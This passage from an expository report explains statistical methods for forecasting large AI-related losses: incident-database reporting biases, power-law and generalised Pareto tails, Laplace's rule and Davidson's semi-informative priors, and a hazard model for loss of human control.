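To show what experts could do, the authors set the DMV data aside and read the AIID's self-driving reports. They excluded Teslas, because a human supervises them, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mostly follow miles driven. They identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion around June 2022 and its withdrawal after October 2023. They say two of these match important shifts in their statistical analysis. The closest shifts in the DMV record are in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months earlier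 than the Cruise dates.

This is a weak test because the authors had already analyzed the DMV data and no independent panel took part. They also assumed that safety did not get worse, which is one of the things a panel would need to find out. They acknowledge that their reasoning detects changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. They show that a knowledgeable reader can infer something about E from incident reports, but they do not test whether experts can estimate r.

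### More news and more searching

Incident counts in the OECD's monitor have grown about as fast as those in the AIID. The monitor's average rose from 92 media-reported incidents a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, or about 52 percent a year. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar average for 2025, about 330 a month. The similar growth in the OECD and AIID counts is weak evidence of growing harm, because both depend on the news and would rise together if journalists simply wrote more about AI.

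One reason for caution about the rise in recorded incidents is that they have fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page. If so, AI news has grown even faster than the incident count. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because more stories about stock prices or new products would lower it without preventing any harm. News volume is a rough measure of attention to AI and only a very indirect measure of its use.

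Shares can also mislead because a theme's share of reports can fall while its number of reports rises. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that the proportion of coverage is increasing for some, intermittent for others and declining for the rest. If a theme fell from 20 to 10 percent of reports while the total rose from 92 to 324 a month, its count would rise from about 18 to 32 a month.

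The monitor also lists hazards, including warnings about harm that has not happened. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, eight were hazards, among them a call for regulation by the UN's human rights chief and a television interview with Anthropic's chief executive. Two entries covered the same appeal by AI executives to slow development. A month with many public warnings could therefore raise the combined total of incidents and hazards even if AI systems caused no more harm than before.

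The AIID's total depends on where its editors look. The database added 101 IDs from August to October 2025, 108 and 109 in the next two quarters, and 148 from May to July 2026. Atherton says that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to search local coverage and work backwards. That search produced 15 of the 148 IDs, including six for events in 2025. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

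In the previous quarter, Atherton had run similar searches in other Balkan and Southeastern European news sources. Those searches found fake medical advertisements from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria. The count for 2024 rose in 2026 because an editor had searched more Croatian and Bulgarian news. Nowcasting based on the usual delay would not have predicted this, and without such searches the incidents might never have entered the database.

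### When a biased count is good enough

A biased count can still measure growth if the bias is stable. If a database always records 5 percent of harmful events, a doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 events doubles the count from 100 to 200. Quetelet relied on the same reasoning when he used the crimes known to the courts. A slow change in the recorded share distorts the growth estimate only modestly. If the share grows by 5 percent a year, recorded growth of 48 percent corresponds to real growth of 41 percent.

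The bias is most likely to be stable when the reporting rules, sources and search effort all stay the same. California's collision reports nearly meet these conditions because the law fixes what companies must report. The AIID's annual totals since 2022 fall well short of them. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny, and his own searches have since widened the coverage. A forecaster could get a steadier series by counting only incidents from a fixed list of news outlets and leaving out special collections such as the one from Kosovo.

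The recorded count may be the right quantity for planning the work of handling reports, because an editor has to process every submission, whether it results from a more dangerous system or a more attentive journalist. Abraham and colleagues therefore corrected their counts only for late reports when they forecast deepfake incidents for operational planning. Their three models gave 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year, a range too wide to determine how many staff to hire.

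Even then, the count must measure the workload being planned for. A regulator cannot plan from the AIID's total because, as Booth notes, European and Californian laws require developers to report only the most serious incidents. The AIID's managers also cannot treat their total as a measure of outside demand, because it depends partly on how many hours the editors spend searching.

For the illustrative crisis, reporting bias matters mainly because it varies with the size of the harm. Journalists miss many small scams but would be unlikely to miss a billion-dollar loss, although they might not learn that AI had caused it. Better coverage therefore adds mostly small incidents. If better coverage alone raised the recorded count from 400 to 800 a year, a forecaster who still assumed that one incident in 10,000 reaches a billion dollars would double the estimated rate of crises from 0.04 to 0.08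 a year, even though the danger had not changed.

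## From the number of incidents to the chance of a very large one

Forecasters who care about disasters can avoid much of the reporting problem by counting only incidents above a size that journalists rarely miss. They must then estimate how many of those incidents will be very large. Insurers do this with a frequency-severity model, which combines how often losses happen with how large they tend to be.

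### Combining frequency and severity

The usual version is the compound Poisson process, which Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take from insurance as a starting point for AI risk. Incidents arrive at rate λ. Each has a size Z, drawn independently from one severity distribution, and the total loss by time t is the sum of the sizes of the N incidents so far:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

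On average, this total is λt times the mean size. The chance of a single very large incident depends instead on P(Z > s), the probability that an incident exceeds some size s. If every incident has this same chance, independently of the others, the large incidents form a smaller Poisson process of their own, with rate λ × P(Z > s). The formula for the chance of an event then becomes:

P(at least one above s in time T) = 1 − exp(−λT × P(Z > s))

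Suppose that 40 of the 400 incidents recorded each year cost more than 1 million dollars, and that one in 1,000 of those costs more than 1 billion. The rate of crises is then 0.04 a year, and the chance of at least one in five years is again 18 percent. Because such a small fraction is hard to measure directly, forecasters fit a curve to the sizes of past incidents and extend it to sizes not yet seen.

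### Power-law and generalised Pareto tails

The simplest such curve is a power law. Above a threshold u, it has the form

P(Z > z) = (z/u)^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. Each tenfold increase in size makes incidents rarer by a factor of 10^α, which is about 32 if α is 1.5, exactly 10 if α is 1, and only 5 if α is 0.7. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. The average of the recorded losses then never settles down, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to drag it upwards.

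To estimate α, the forecaster discards every incident below the threshold, takes the logarithm of z/u for each of the n that remain, and divides n by the sum of those logarithms. Suppose four incidents cost 1.3, 2, 3 and 7 million dollars and the threshold is 1 million. The logarithms add up to 4.0, so the estimate of α is 1.0. If the largest incident had cost 70 million instead of 7 million, the estimate would be 0.63.

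The generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible:

P(Z > z) = (1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the curve falls off like a power law with α = 1/ξ for very large incidents, and matches it exactly when σ = uξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and huge incidents are extremely rare. If ξ is negative, no incident can exceed u − σ/ξ. Statisticians favour this distribution because it approximates the tails of many other distributions above a high enough threshold. Researchers also use it to extrapolate from test queries to rare outputs of AI models.

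Both curves need a threshold, and no theory determines where to set it. If it is too low, ordinary incidents dominate the fit and can bias the estimate of the tail, but if it is too high, few incidents remain to fit. One common method is to try many thresholds and keep the one with the smallest maximum gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Another is to plot the average amount by which incidents above each threshold exceed it, then pick the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly a straight line, as it would be under a generalised Pareto distribution.

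### The illustrative crisis at three exponents

In the illustrative crisis example, 40 incidents a year exceed 1 million dollars, and their sizes follow a power law with tail exponent α. Both inputs are invented. A crisis is an incident of at least 1 billion dollars, which is 1,000 times the threshold, so the fraction of these incidents that become crises is 1,000^(−α).

| Tail exponent α | Fraction reaching 1 billion dollars | Crises per year | Chance in five years |
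|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.0013 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 18% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | 0.32 | 80% |

All three rows have the same number of incidents, so a forecaster who knew the annual count exactly still couldn't choose between 0.6 and 80 percent. In this model, only the sizes of the incidents provide information about α. A large error in the count matters less than a modest error in the exponent. Doubling the count to 80 a year raises the middle row from 18 to 33 percent, while lowering α from 1 to 0.7 multiplies the rate of crises by eight.

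One year of data, with 40 incidents, would give λ a standard error of about 16 percent. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of incidents, or 0.16 if α is 1. The error in α matters much more because α is an exponent on 1,000, so an error of 0.16 changes the rate of crises by a factor of three. A 90 percent interval for α runs from 0.74 to 1.26, which corresponds to a five-year chance of a crisis from 70 percent down to 3 percent. Five years of data, with 200 incidents, would narrow the range for that chance to between 9 and 36 percent, provided that the severity distribution was a power law and did not change during those years.

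### Attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this kind of model to a far longer record than AI has, covering 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They asked how likely it was that at least one attack in those forty years would kill 2,749 people or more, the reported toll in New York on 11 September 2001. They removed that attack from the data so that it would not influence the estimate. The largest remaining attack, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

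They then drew a new sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, with replacement, so some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They fitted a power law to the attacks in this sample that killed at least 10 people and calculated the chance that one or more would kill at least 2,749. They repeated this 10,000 times, averaged the results, and used the spread between samples to get a 90 percent interval.

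The tail exponent was about 1.4. (Clauset and Woodard report 2.4 because they describe the probability of each exact size instead of the probability of exceeding it.) About 994 attacks killed 10 or more people, and 2,749 deaths is about 275 times that threshold, so the expected number of attacks at least that deadly is 994 × 275^(−1.4), or 0.38. This rough calculation implies a 32 percent chance of at least one such attack, close to their 30 percent.

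They also let the threshold vary between samples and tried two curves that resemble a power law over the range of the data but fall faster beyond it. Their central estimates ran from 11 to 35 percent, and they concluded that the attack was not a statistical outlier. Including the interval around each estimate widens the range to 6 to 67 percent.

The journal printed six replies, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. In one, Reich and Porter (2013) fitted generalised Pareto tails to the same data at three thresholds. The table combines their results with those of Clauset and Woodard, who fitted the other curves.

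| Curve | Threshold (deaths) | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law | re-estimated in each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 10 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Generalised Pareto | 10 | 9% | 3–18% |
| Generalised Pareto | 50 | 1% | 0–7% |
| Generalised Pareto | 100 | about 0% | 0–0.2% |

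At the highest threshold, only 33 attacks remain and the fitted shape is slightly negative, so the curve has a maximum at about 3,350 deaths and makes attacks near that size almost impossible. Reich and Porter prefer the higher thresholds because their plot of average excesses suggests that a threshold of 10 is too low for their curve. But the last row gives at most one chance in 500 to an attack that did happen. Either that attack had different origins from the others or the fitted tail is too light, and 33 data points are too few to tell which.

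Mohler (2013) found a similar sensitivity in attacks with explosives. A single power law gave a 37 percent chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September, but it fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly. When he let the exponent change at 80 deaths, the chance fell to about 4 percent. He chose 80 by eye, and the improvement in fit was only suggestive (p = 0.07). He also noted that the method can miss such a change in the exponent because it minimizes the largest gap between two cumulative curves, and in the far tail both curves are so close to 1 that even a serious misfit produces a tiny gap.

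In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended the power law as the only candidate with published explanations of why terrorist attacks would follow it. They added that raising the threshold shrinks the sample, which makes flexible curves more likely to fit noise. They conceded that statistics has no clear rule for choosing between curves fitted to different amounts of data.

The published intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the procedure on artificial data where the true chance of a catastrophe was known. In four of six set-ups, the 90 percent intervals contained the true value about 90 percent of the time. In the other two, they did so only 64 and 71 percent of the time. One of those two used data with a generalised Pareto tail, for which the procedure tended to set the threshold too low and estimate too heavy a tail.

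Clauset and Woodard then put the attack back into the data and estimated the chance of another on that scale from 2012 to 2021. Their curves gave a chance of 4 to 12 percent with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 percent with 2,000, and 64 to 94 percent with 10,000. The number of attacks affected the result more than the choice of curve, as Mohler observed, because it varied 25-fold between scenarios. His own model, in which the rate drifts over time, put the decade close to the middle scenario.

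### What a yes-or-no forecast leaves out

Even a perfect answer to the question about the illustrative crisis would reveal little about how much money people will lose. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, has long made this objection to yes-or-no forecasting. He set it out in a 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose forecasting tournaments consist largely of yes-or-no questions. They argued that a yes-or-no bet has a fixed payoff, however large the event, whereas most real exposures have no such limit. Someone who is good at yes-or-no bets can therefore still be ruined by the losses from one extreme event.

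The power law shows how large the difference can be. If α is above 1, the average size of an incident that exceeds s is s × α/(α − 1). Suppose crises happen at a rate of 0.04 a year in two worlds, one with α = 1.5 and the other with α = 1.1. A forecaster should give a crisis an 18 percent chance in both. But the average crisis costs 3 billion dollars in the first world and 11 billion in the second, so an insurer would need to charge a higher premium in the second. At α = 1, the average is infinite unless losses are capped. With a cap of 100 trillion dollars, roughly a year of world output, the average is 11.5 billion dollars, and losses between 10 and 100 trillion contribute as much to that average as losses between 1 and 10 billion.

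Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about what follows from this. Taleb and other co-authors argued that forecasting tournaments are a poor guide to risks with heavy tails. In 2022, Tetlock and two colleagues replied that tournaments were never meant to estimate such tails, and that improving probability judgments does not compete with guarding against extreme losses. Taleb is right on the narrow point, because a Brier score is the same whether the crisis costs 1.1 billion dollars or 1 trillion. A government deciding whether to set up an emergency team may need only the probability, but one deciding how much money to set aside also needs the severity distribution. A forecaster can estimate part of that distribution by asking yes-or-no questions at several thresholds, such as 1, 10 and 100 billion dollars.

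### What is known about the size of AI incidents

For AI, the exponent is almost unknown, because no public database consistently records losses in dollars. The closest substitute is MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database in 13 categories of harm. Users can chart, for example, how many incidents a year caused severe or catastrophic harm. According to MIT, the model's ratings match an expert consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other, but some are likely to be wrong. MIT also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample, and advises readers to treat trends as indicative.

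These ratings can show whether severe incidents are becoming more common, but they can't be used to estimate a tail exponent, which requires amounts rather than grades. Even a crude count of incidents above two dollar thresholds would be more useful. If 40 incidents a year exceed 1 million dollars and four of them exceed 10 million, α is about 1 and the five-year chance of a crisis is 18 percent. The estimate would still be fragile. With three incidents above 10 million instead of four, the chance would fall to 8 percent, and with five it would rise to 32 percent.

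*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) claims that AI incidents are becoming rarer per use while the largest losses are growing. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the co-authors include employees of the insurers Generali and QBE, the insurance broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Not every author endorses every claim. Several of these companies would profit from a large market in AI insurance, and the two claims conveniently support one by presenting AI as safe enough to insure but dangerous enough to need insurance.

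The first claim rests on the underwriting company's own analysis of public data. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents doubled each year while its index of use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent in two years. The authors admit that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the indices combine very different things. Even if the 80 percent figure is right, the number of incidents quadrupled, and the chance of a crisis depends on that number.

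The authors mainly use examples to support the claim that losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The authors also suggest that lawsuits over deaths could settle for millions or tens of millions each. The solar company's claim is an allegation, the settlement figures are guesses, and the authors chose the cases to illustrate a trend. The record loss can also be expected to rise as incidents become more numerous, even if the severity distribution stays the same. If α is 1, the typical largest loss of the year grows in proportion to the number of incidents, so it quadruples when incidents quadruple. Evidence that the tail is getting heavier would have to show a rise in the fraction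 of incidents above a fixed size.

### Whether small and large incidents have the same causes

Extending a curve from million-dollar incidents to billion-dollar ones assumes that the same process produces both. Reich and Porter compare the problem to extreme rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms bring most of the rain but tropical storms cause most of the extremes. A record of thunderstorms may be a poor guide to tropical storms. Similarly, Reich and Porter doubt that 853 terrorist attacks with more than 10 deaths are all comparable to the 11 September attacks.

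Clauset and Woodard suggest that the smooth fit across all sizes may mean large and small attacks have similar origins, but a mixture of different processes can also look smooth. Schoenberg (2013) points out that attack sizes could closely follow a power law whether or not the attacks are independent draws from one distribution. Clauset and Woodard's estimates changed when they split their data. For the full set, they had estimated a 30 to 35 percent chance of including an attack on the scale of 11 September. For international attacks alone, which made up 12 percent of the set and had a much heavier tail, the estimate was 48 percent. A subset cannot be more likely than the full set to include such an attack, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong, although their wide intervals overlap. Fitting each type of weapon separately and combining the results gave 56 percent.

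AI incidents seem even less likely to share a single process. The Taiwanese romance scam allegedly took about 1,400 dollars from each victim. At that rate, it would need more than 700,000 victims to reach a billion dollars, and the police would probably notice well before then. A fault in a widely used model could cause a billion dollars of damage quite differently. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of firms at once. They compare this with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which cost the United States an estimated tens of billions of dollars. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a more extreme possibility, using a toy model without data. Losses stay at zero until some property of an AI system crosses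 a critical value, and beyond it they follow a heavy-tailed distribution. If losses behaved this way, a long record of harmless operation would give no information about how large they will be.

A forecaster can partly test the assumption by raising the threshold and checking whether α stays about the same, or by fitting each type of incident, such as scams or software failures, separately. Neither test can detect a process that has not yet produced an incident. Suppose ordinary AI incidents costing more than 1 million dollars occur 40 times a year, with α = 1.5, and failures of a shared model occur 0.03 times a year, half of them costing more than a billion. The ordinary incidents alone imply a 0.6 percent chance of a billion-dollar crisis in five years. Adding the shared failures raises it to 8 percent. There is an 86 percent chance that five years of data would contain no shared failures,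 only about 200 ordinary incidents. The forecaster's model would then fit the data well but underestimate the chance of a crisis by a factor of 12.

The error can also go the other way. If scams have a practical ceiling of 100 million dollars, a power law fitted to them will predict billion-dollar scams that cannot happen. In both cases, the forecaster loses the main advantage of the frequency-severity model, which is using common incidents as evidence about rare ones. The forecaster would then have to estimate the rate of shared failures directly, perhaps by borrowing a severity distribution from another field, or imagine how such failures might happen.

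### Events that nobody has imagined

Carpenter and colleagues propose a systematic way to imagine catastrophic events. They divide them into events that have happened, events that someone has imagined, and events that nobody has imagined yet. Past incidents provide a rate and an average loss only for the first group. An analyst who relies on them makes the mistake Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is believing that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

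As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. They sketch one such scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway. An agency would add the underwriters' estimates to those from real incidents, publish the total, and commission the next scenario. The United States Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the time of day and wind direction specified.

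They also calculate how much expected loss an analyst would miss by skipping this exercise. If an imagined type of event has annual rate λ and average loss ξ, and the analyst would have thought of it anyway with probability π, the estimate of annual losses is too low by (1 − π)λξ on average. For a scenario with a 1 percent chance a year and a loss of 5 billion dollars, the expected loss λξ is 50 million dollars a year. An analyst with a 20 percent chance of thinking of it would leave out 40 million dollars a year on average.

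Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to keep a vivid story from seeming likely just because it is vivid. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this could fail if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. A single scenario could then push the estimated risk high enough for a regulator to halt a technology without good reason, especially in the early rounds.

The proposal is a mathematical model that has not yet been tried. It assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, although there are no real events to correct them. It also assumes that average losses are finite, which excludes power laws with an exponent of 1 or less, the cases in which imagination would matter most. Adding up scenarios can also count the same danger twice. If underwriters gave three new billion-dollar scenarios a chance of 0.5 percent a year each, adding them to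 the power law's rate of 0.04 a year would raise the five-year chance of the illustrative crisis from 18 to 24 percent. But the power law was meant to cover every kind of incident, so the forecaster can add the scenarios only after deciding that the curve left them out.

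## Hazard rates for events that have not happened yet

A forecaster who doubts that small incidents reveal much about billion-dollar ones can also estimate a hazard rate from how long the world has gone without a crisis.

### Hazard and cumulative hazard

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event will happen, given that it has not happened yet. For example, few newborns will die at age 100, because few will live that long, but someone who reaches 100 has roughly a one in three chance of dying within a year.

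If λ(t) is the hazard at time t, the cumulative hazard H adds it up over the whole period, and the chance of the event follows from H:

H = ∫ λ(t) dt

P = 1 − exp(−H)

This is the Poisson formula with H in place of λT, so it also works when the hazard changes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = −ln(1 − 0.75), or 1.386.

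Unlike a probability, a hazard can exceed 1. In one of Gan's scenarios it reaches 1.20 a month, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed at that level.

Very different hazards can add up to the same H. For the illustrative crisis, the steady 0.04 a year gives H = 0.2 over five years, and so does a hazard that starts at about 0.0065 in 2027 and doubles every year. But the chance of a crisis in 2027 is 3.9 percent with the steady hazard and 0.6 percent with the rising one. More than half of the rising hazard's total falls in 2031. An insurer selling one-year policies would need to know which hazard was right.

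### Laplace's rule of succession

If the illustrative crisis has not happened by the end of 2026, dividing zero crises by the number of years gives a hazard rate of zero, which is surely too low. Pierre-Simon Laplace studied the same problem by asking how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

His rule of succession assumes that the event has the same unknown chance p each year, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. For a given p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m quiet years is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing 1/(n + m + 1) by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m years are quiet after n quiet ones, and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

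P(at least one event in the next m years) = m/(n + m + 1)

The forecaster must choose when to start counting years without a crisis. Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, gives 70 years and a 7 percent chance of a crisis between 2027 and 2031. Counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives ten years and a 31 percent chance. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives four years and a 50 percent chance.

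In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson recommends starting the count when the event became markedly more likely. No AI program of the 1950s could have cost anyone a billion dollars, so the early quiet years are weak evidence about the danger now. If several start dates seem plausible, he suggests averaging the results, which here gives 29 percent. A forecaster can also, he adds, give less weight to start dates that made the quiet record less likely. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of 70 quiet years is one in 71, compared with one in five for four quiet years. Weighting the three dates this way raises the average to 42 percent.

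### Why the estimate falls as quiet years pass

Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives the next decade a one in three chance of an earthquake. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48 percent for the same period. With shorter trials, the answer approaches 50 percent. The seismologists disagree because each started by giving the first trial an even chance of an earthquake, which implies a much higher earthquake rate when a trial lasts a year than when it lasts a decade.

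Sevilla and Erdil remove the trials altogether. They assume a Poisson process with a constant but unknown rate λ, and they choose starting weights for λ that stay the same whether the forecaster measures time in days or years. Those weights are proportional to 1/λ, and with no events to learn from, they do not produce a usable distribution. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event, or virtual success. After a quiet period of length T, the probability density of λ is T × exp(−λT). Averaging exp(−λt), the chance of a further quiet period of length t, over this distribution gives T/(T + t), so

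P(at least one event in the next t years) = t/(T + t)

For the illustrative crisis, this gives a probability of 7 percent with 70 quiet years, 33 percent with 10 and 56 percent with 4. The unit of time no longer matters, but the start date matters as much as before.

The average rate under this rule is 1/T, so it falls from 0.25 a year after four quiet years to 0.1 after ten. The true rate is assumed never to change, but the average falls because each quiet year is evidence that the rate was low all along. For example, suppose the hazard of a crisis is either 0.01 or 0.2 a year and the forecaster considers both equally likely, so the average is 0.105. Five quiet years are much more likely at the lower hazard, so the forecaster gives it more weight and the average drops to 0.063. After ten quiet years it is 0.035.

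For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't put the average rate into the Poisson formula. After four quiet years, an average of 0.25 a year would give a 71 percent chance of a crisis within five years, while the rule gives 56 percent. The plain formula doesn't account for the evidence that another quiet year would provide for a lower rate in later years.

A first crisis would raise the estimate. After S events in a fixed period T, the chance of at least one more in the following time t is 1 − (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1)). If the period starts at the beginning of 2023 and the first crisis happens in 2027, the chance of another in the five years after 2027 would be 75 percent. If 2027 passed without a crisis, the chance of one in those five years would be 50 percent.

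Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual success makes low rates unlikely, so the rule gives poor results when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Four years is so little evidence that the 56 percent for the illustrative crisis comes almost entirely from this starting assumption.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The same problem is worse in Laplace's original rule, which gives any event a 50 percent chance in its first year. Davidson points out that the rule would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, a 50 percent chance of collapsing within a year.

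Davidson (2021) proposed an alternative to Laplace's rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy published. He wanted to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Applied from 1956, Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson did not trust the rule because it would also have given researchers in 1956 a 91 percent chance of success within ten years.

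He kept the repeated trials but let the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failures reduce that chance. The start time and the definition of a trial determine n, the number of failures so far. The chance of success on the next trial is then

1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the special case with N = 2 and v = 1. If v stays at 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability was 1/300 a year, so N = 300. He chose it by comparing AGI with earlier research goals and inventions. After 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of success in the next 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

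A small v means the forecaster has a vague idea of how hard the task is, so each failure lowers the estimate more. Starting from 1/100, fifty failures reduce the annual chance to 1/600 if v is 0.1, to 1/150 if v is 1, and to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, varying v within that range changed the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than one percentage point.

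A low first-trial probability also makes the start date less important. The table applies his rule to the illustrative crisis, with v = 1.

| Chance of a crisis in the first year | 4 quiet years | 10 quiet years | 70 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 50% | 31% | 7% |
| 1 in 25 | 15% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 4% | 3% |

In the bottom row, the forecaster could skip the argument about ChatGPT and Dartmouth because it hardly changes the answer. But the answer now depends on the choice between 1 in 25 and 1 in 100, and the absence of events so far does little to settle that choice.

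Very early start dates are still a problem because they count a year in the Bronze Age as much as a year in a modern laboratory. Counting from 5000 BC reduced the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 0.22 percent. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only about 140 trials and the estimate rose to 3.1 percent.

### Trials measured in researchers and computing power

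A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in either the total years of work that AI researchers had done or the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. He chose first-trial probabilities for the researcher version so that it would match the calendar version if the field grew at 4.3 percent a year, the average for research in the United States. Because AI research seemed to be growing at about 11 percent a year, more trials would occur before 2036, and the central estimate rose from 4 to 8 percent.

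Computing power was growing faster still. Davidson considered two cases for the largest training run in 2036, one costing $100 million and the other $100 billion, with computing about a hundred times cheaper than in 2020. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| One trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
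| 1 percent more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1 percent more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

To combine them, he set initial weights by intuition, with 30 percent on each version and 10 percent on AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. The result was an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) summarizes the method with diagrams but mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4 percent, which is the calendar-year estimate for 2036.

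### Objections to a constant chance per trial

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the model useless, arguing that a "first trial" has no clear meaning or sensible probability and that the chance of success doesn't stay constant. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even with centuries of effort, but by the late 19th century, after decades of work on electricity and materials, success was nearly inevitable. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of filament materials, each with about the same chance of working. The first commenter answered that Edison's tests were only a short stretch at the end of a much longer effort.

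The critic is right about light bulbs, but Davidson had partly anticipated the objection. He also modelled AGI as a sequence of steps that researchers must complete. In that model, the chance of success on the next trial was very low at first, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After a few decades, its results were within a factor of two of those from his simpler model, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain can't rule out that only one is left. This supports the rough size of his estimates, but "first trial" still has no clear meaning. He based his range for the first-trial probability on loose comparisons and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

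The rule also excludes any evidence of how close researchers are to AGI, which Davidson listed as a weakness. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems were far from AGI. The same omission now makes them too low. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a chance of only 2.6 percent by 2036, down from 4.2 percent, because six more trials will have failed and only ten will remain. Many forecasters, by contrast, now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2021, largely because AI systems have improved so much.

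The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that at full speed AI would take about 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A constant hazard rate is hard to defend over a period like that.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan models those 18 months and divides the danger into state hazard and step hazard, a distinction he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates every month the model exists. Step hazard comes from developing a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each advance, however long the advance takes. Gan compares state hazard to the danger a climber faces each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

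The hazard in any month is

λ = (h + k × v) × exp(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is now the speed at which capability grows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as better methods for testing and controlling models. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both kinds of hazard.

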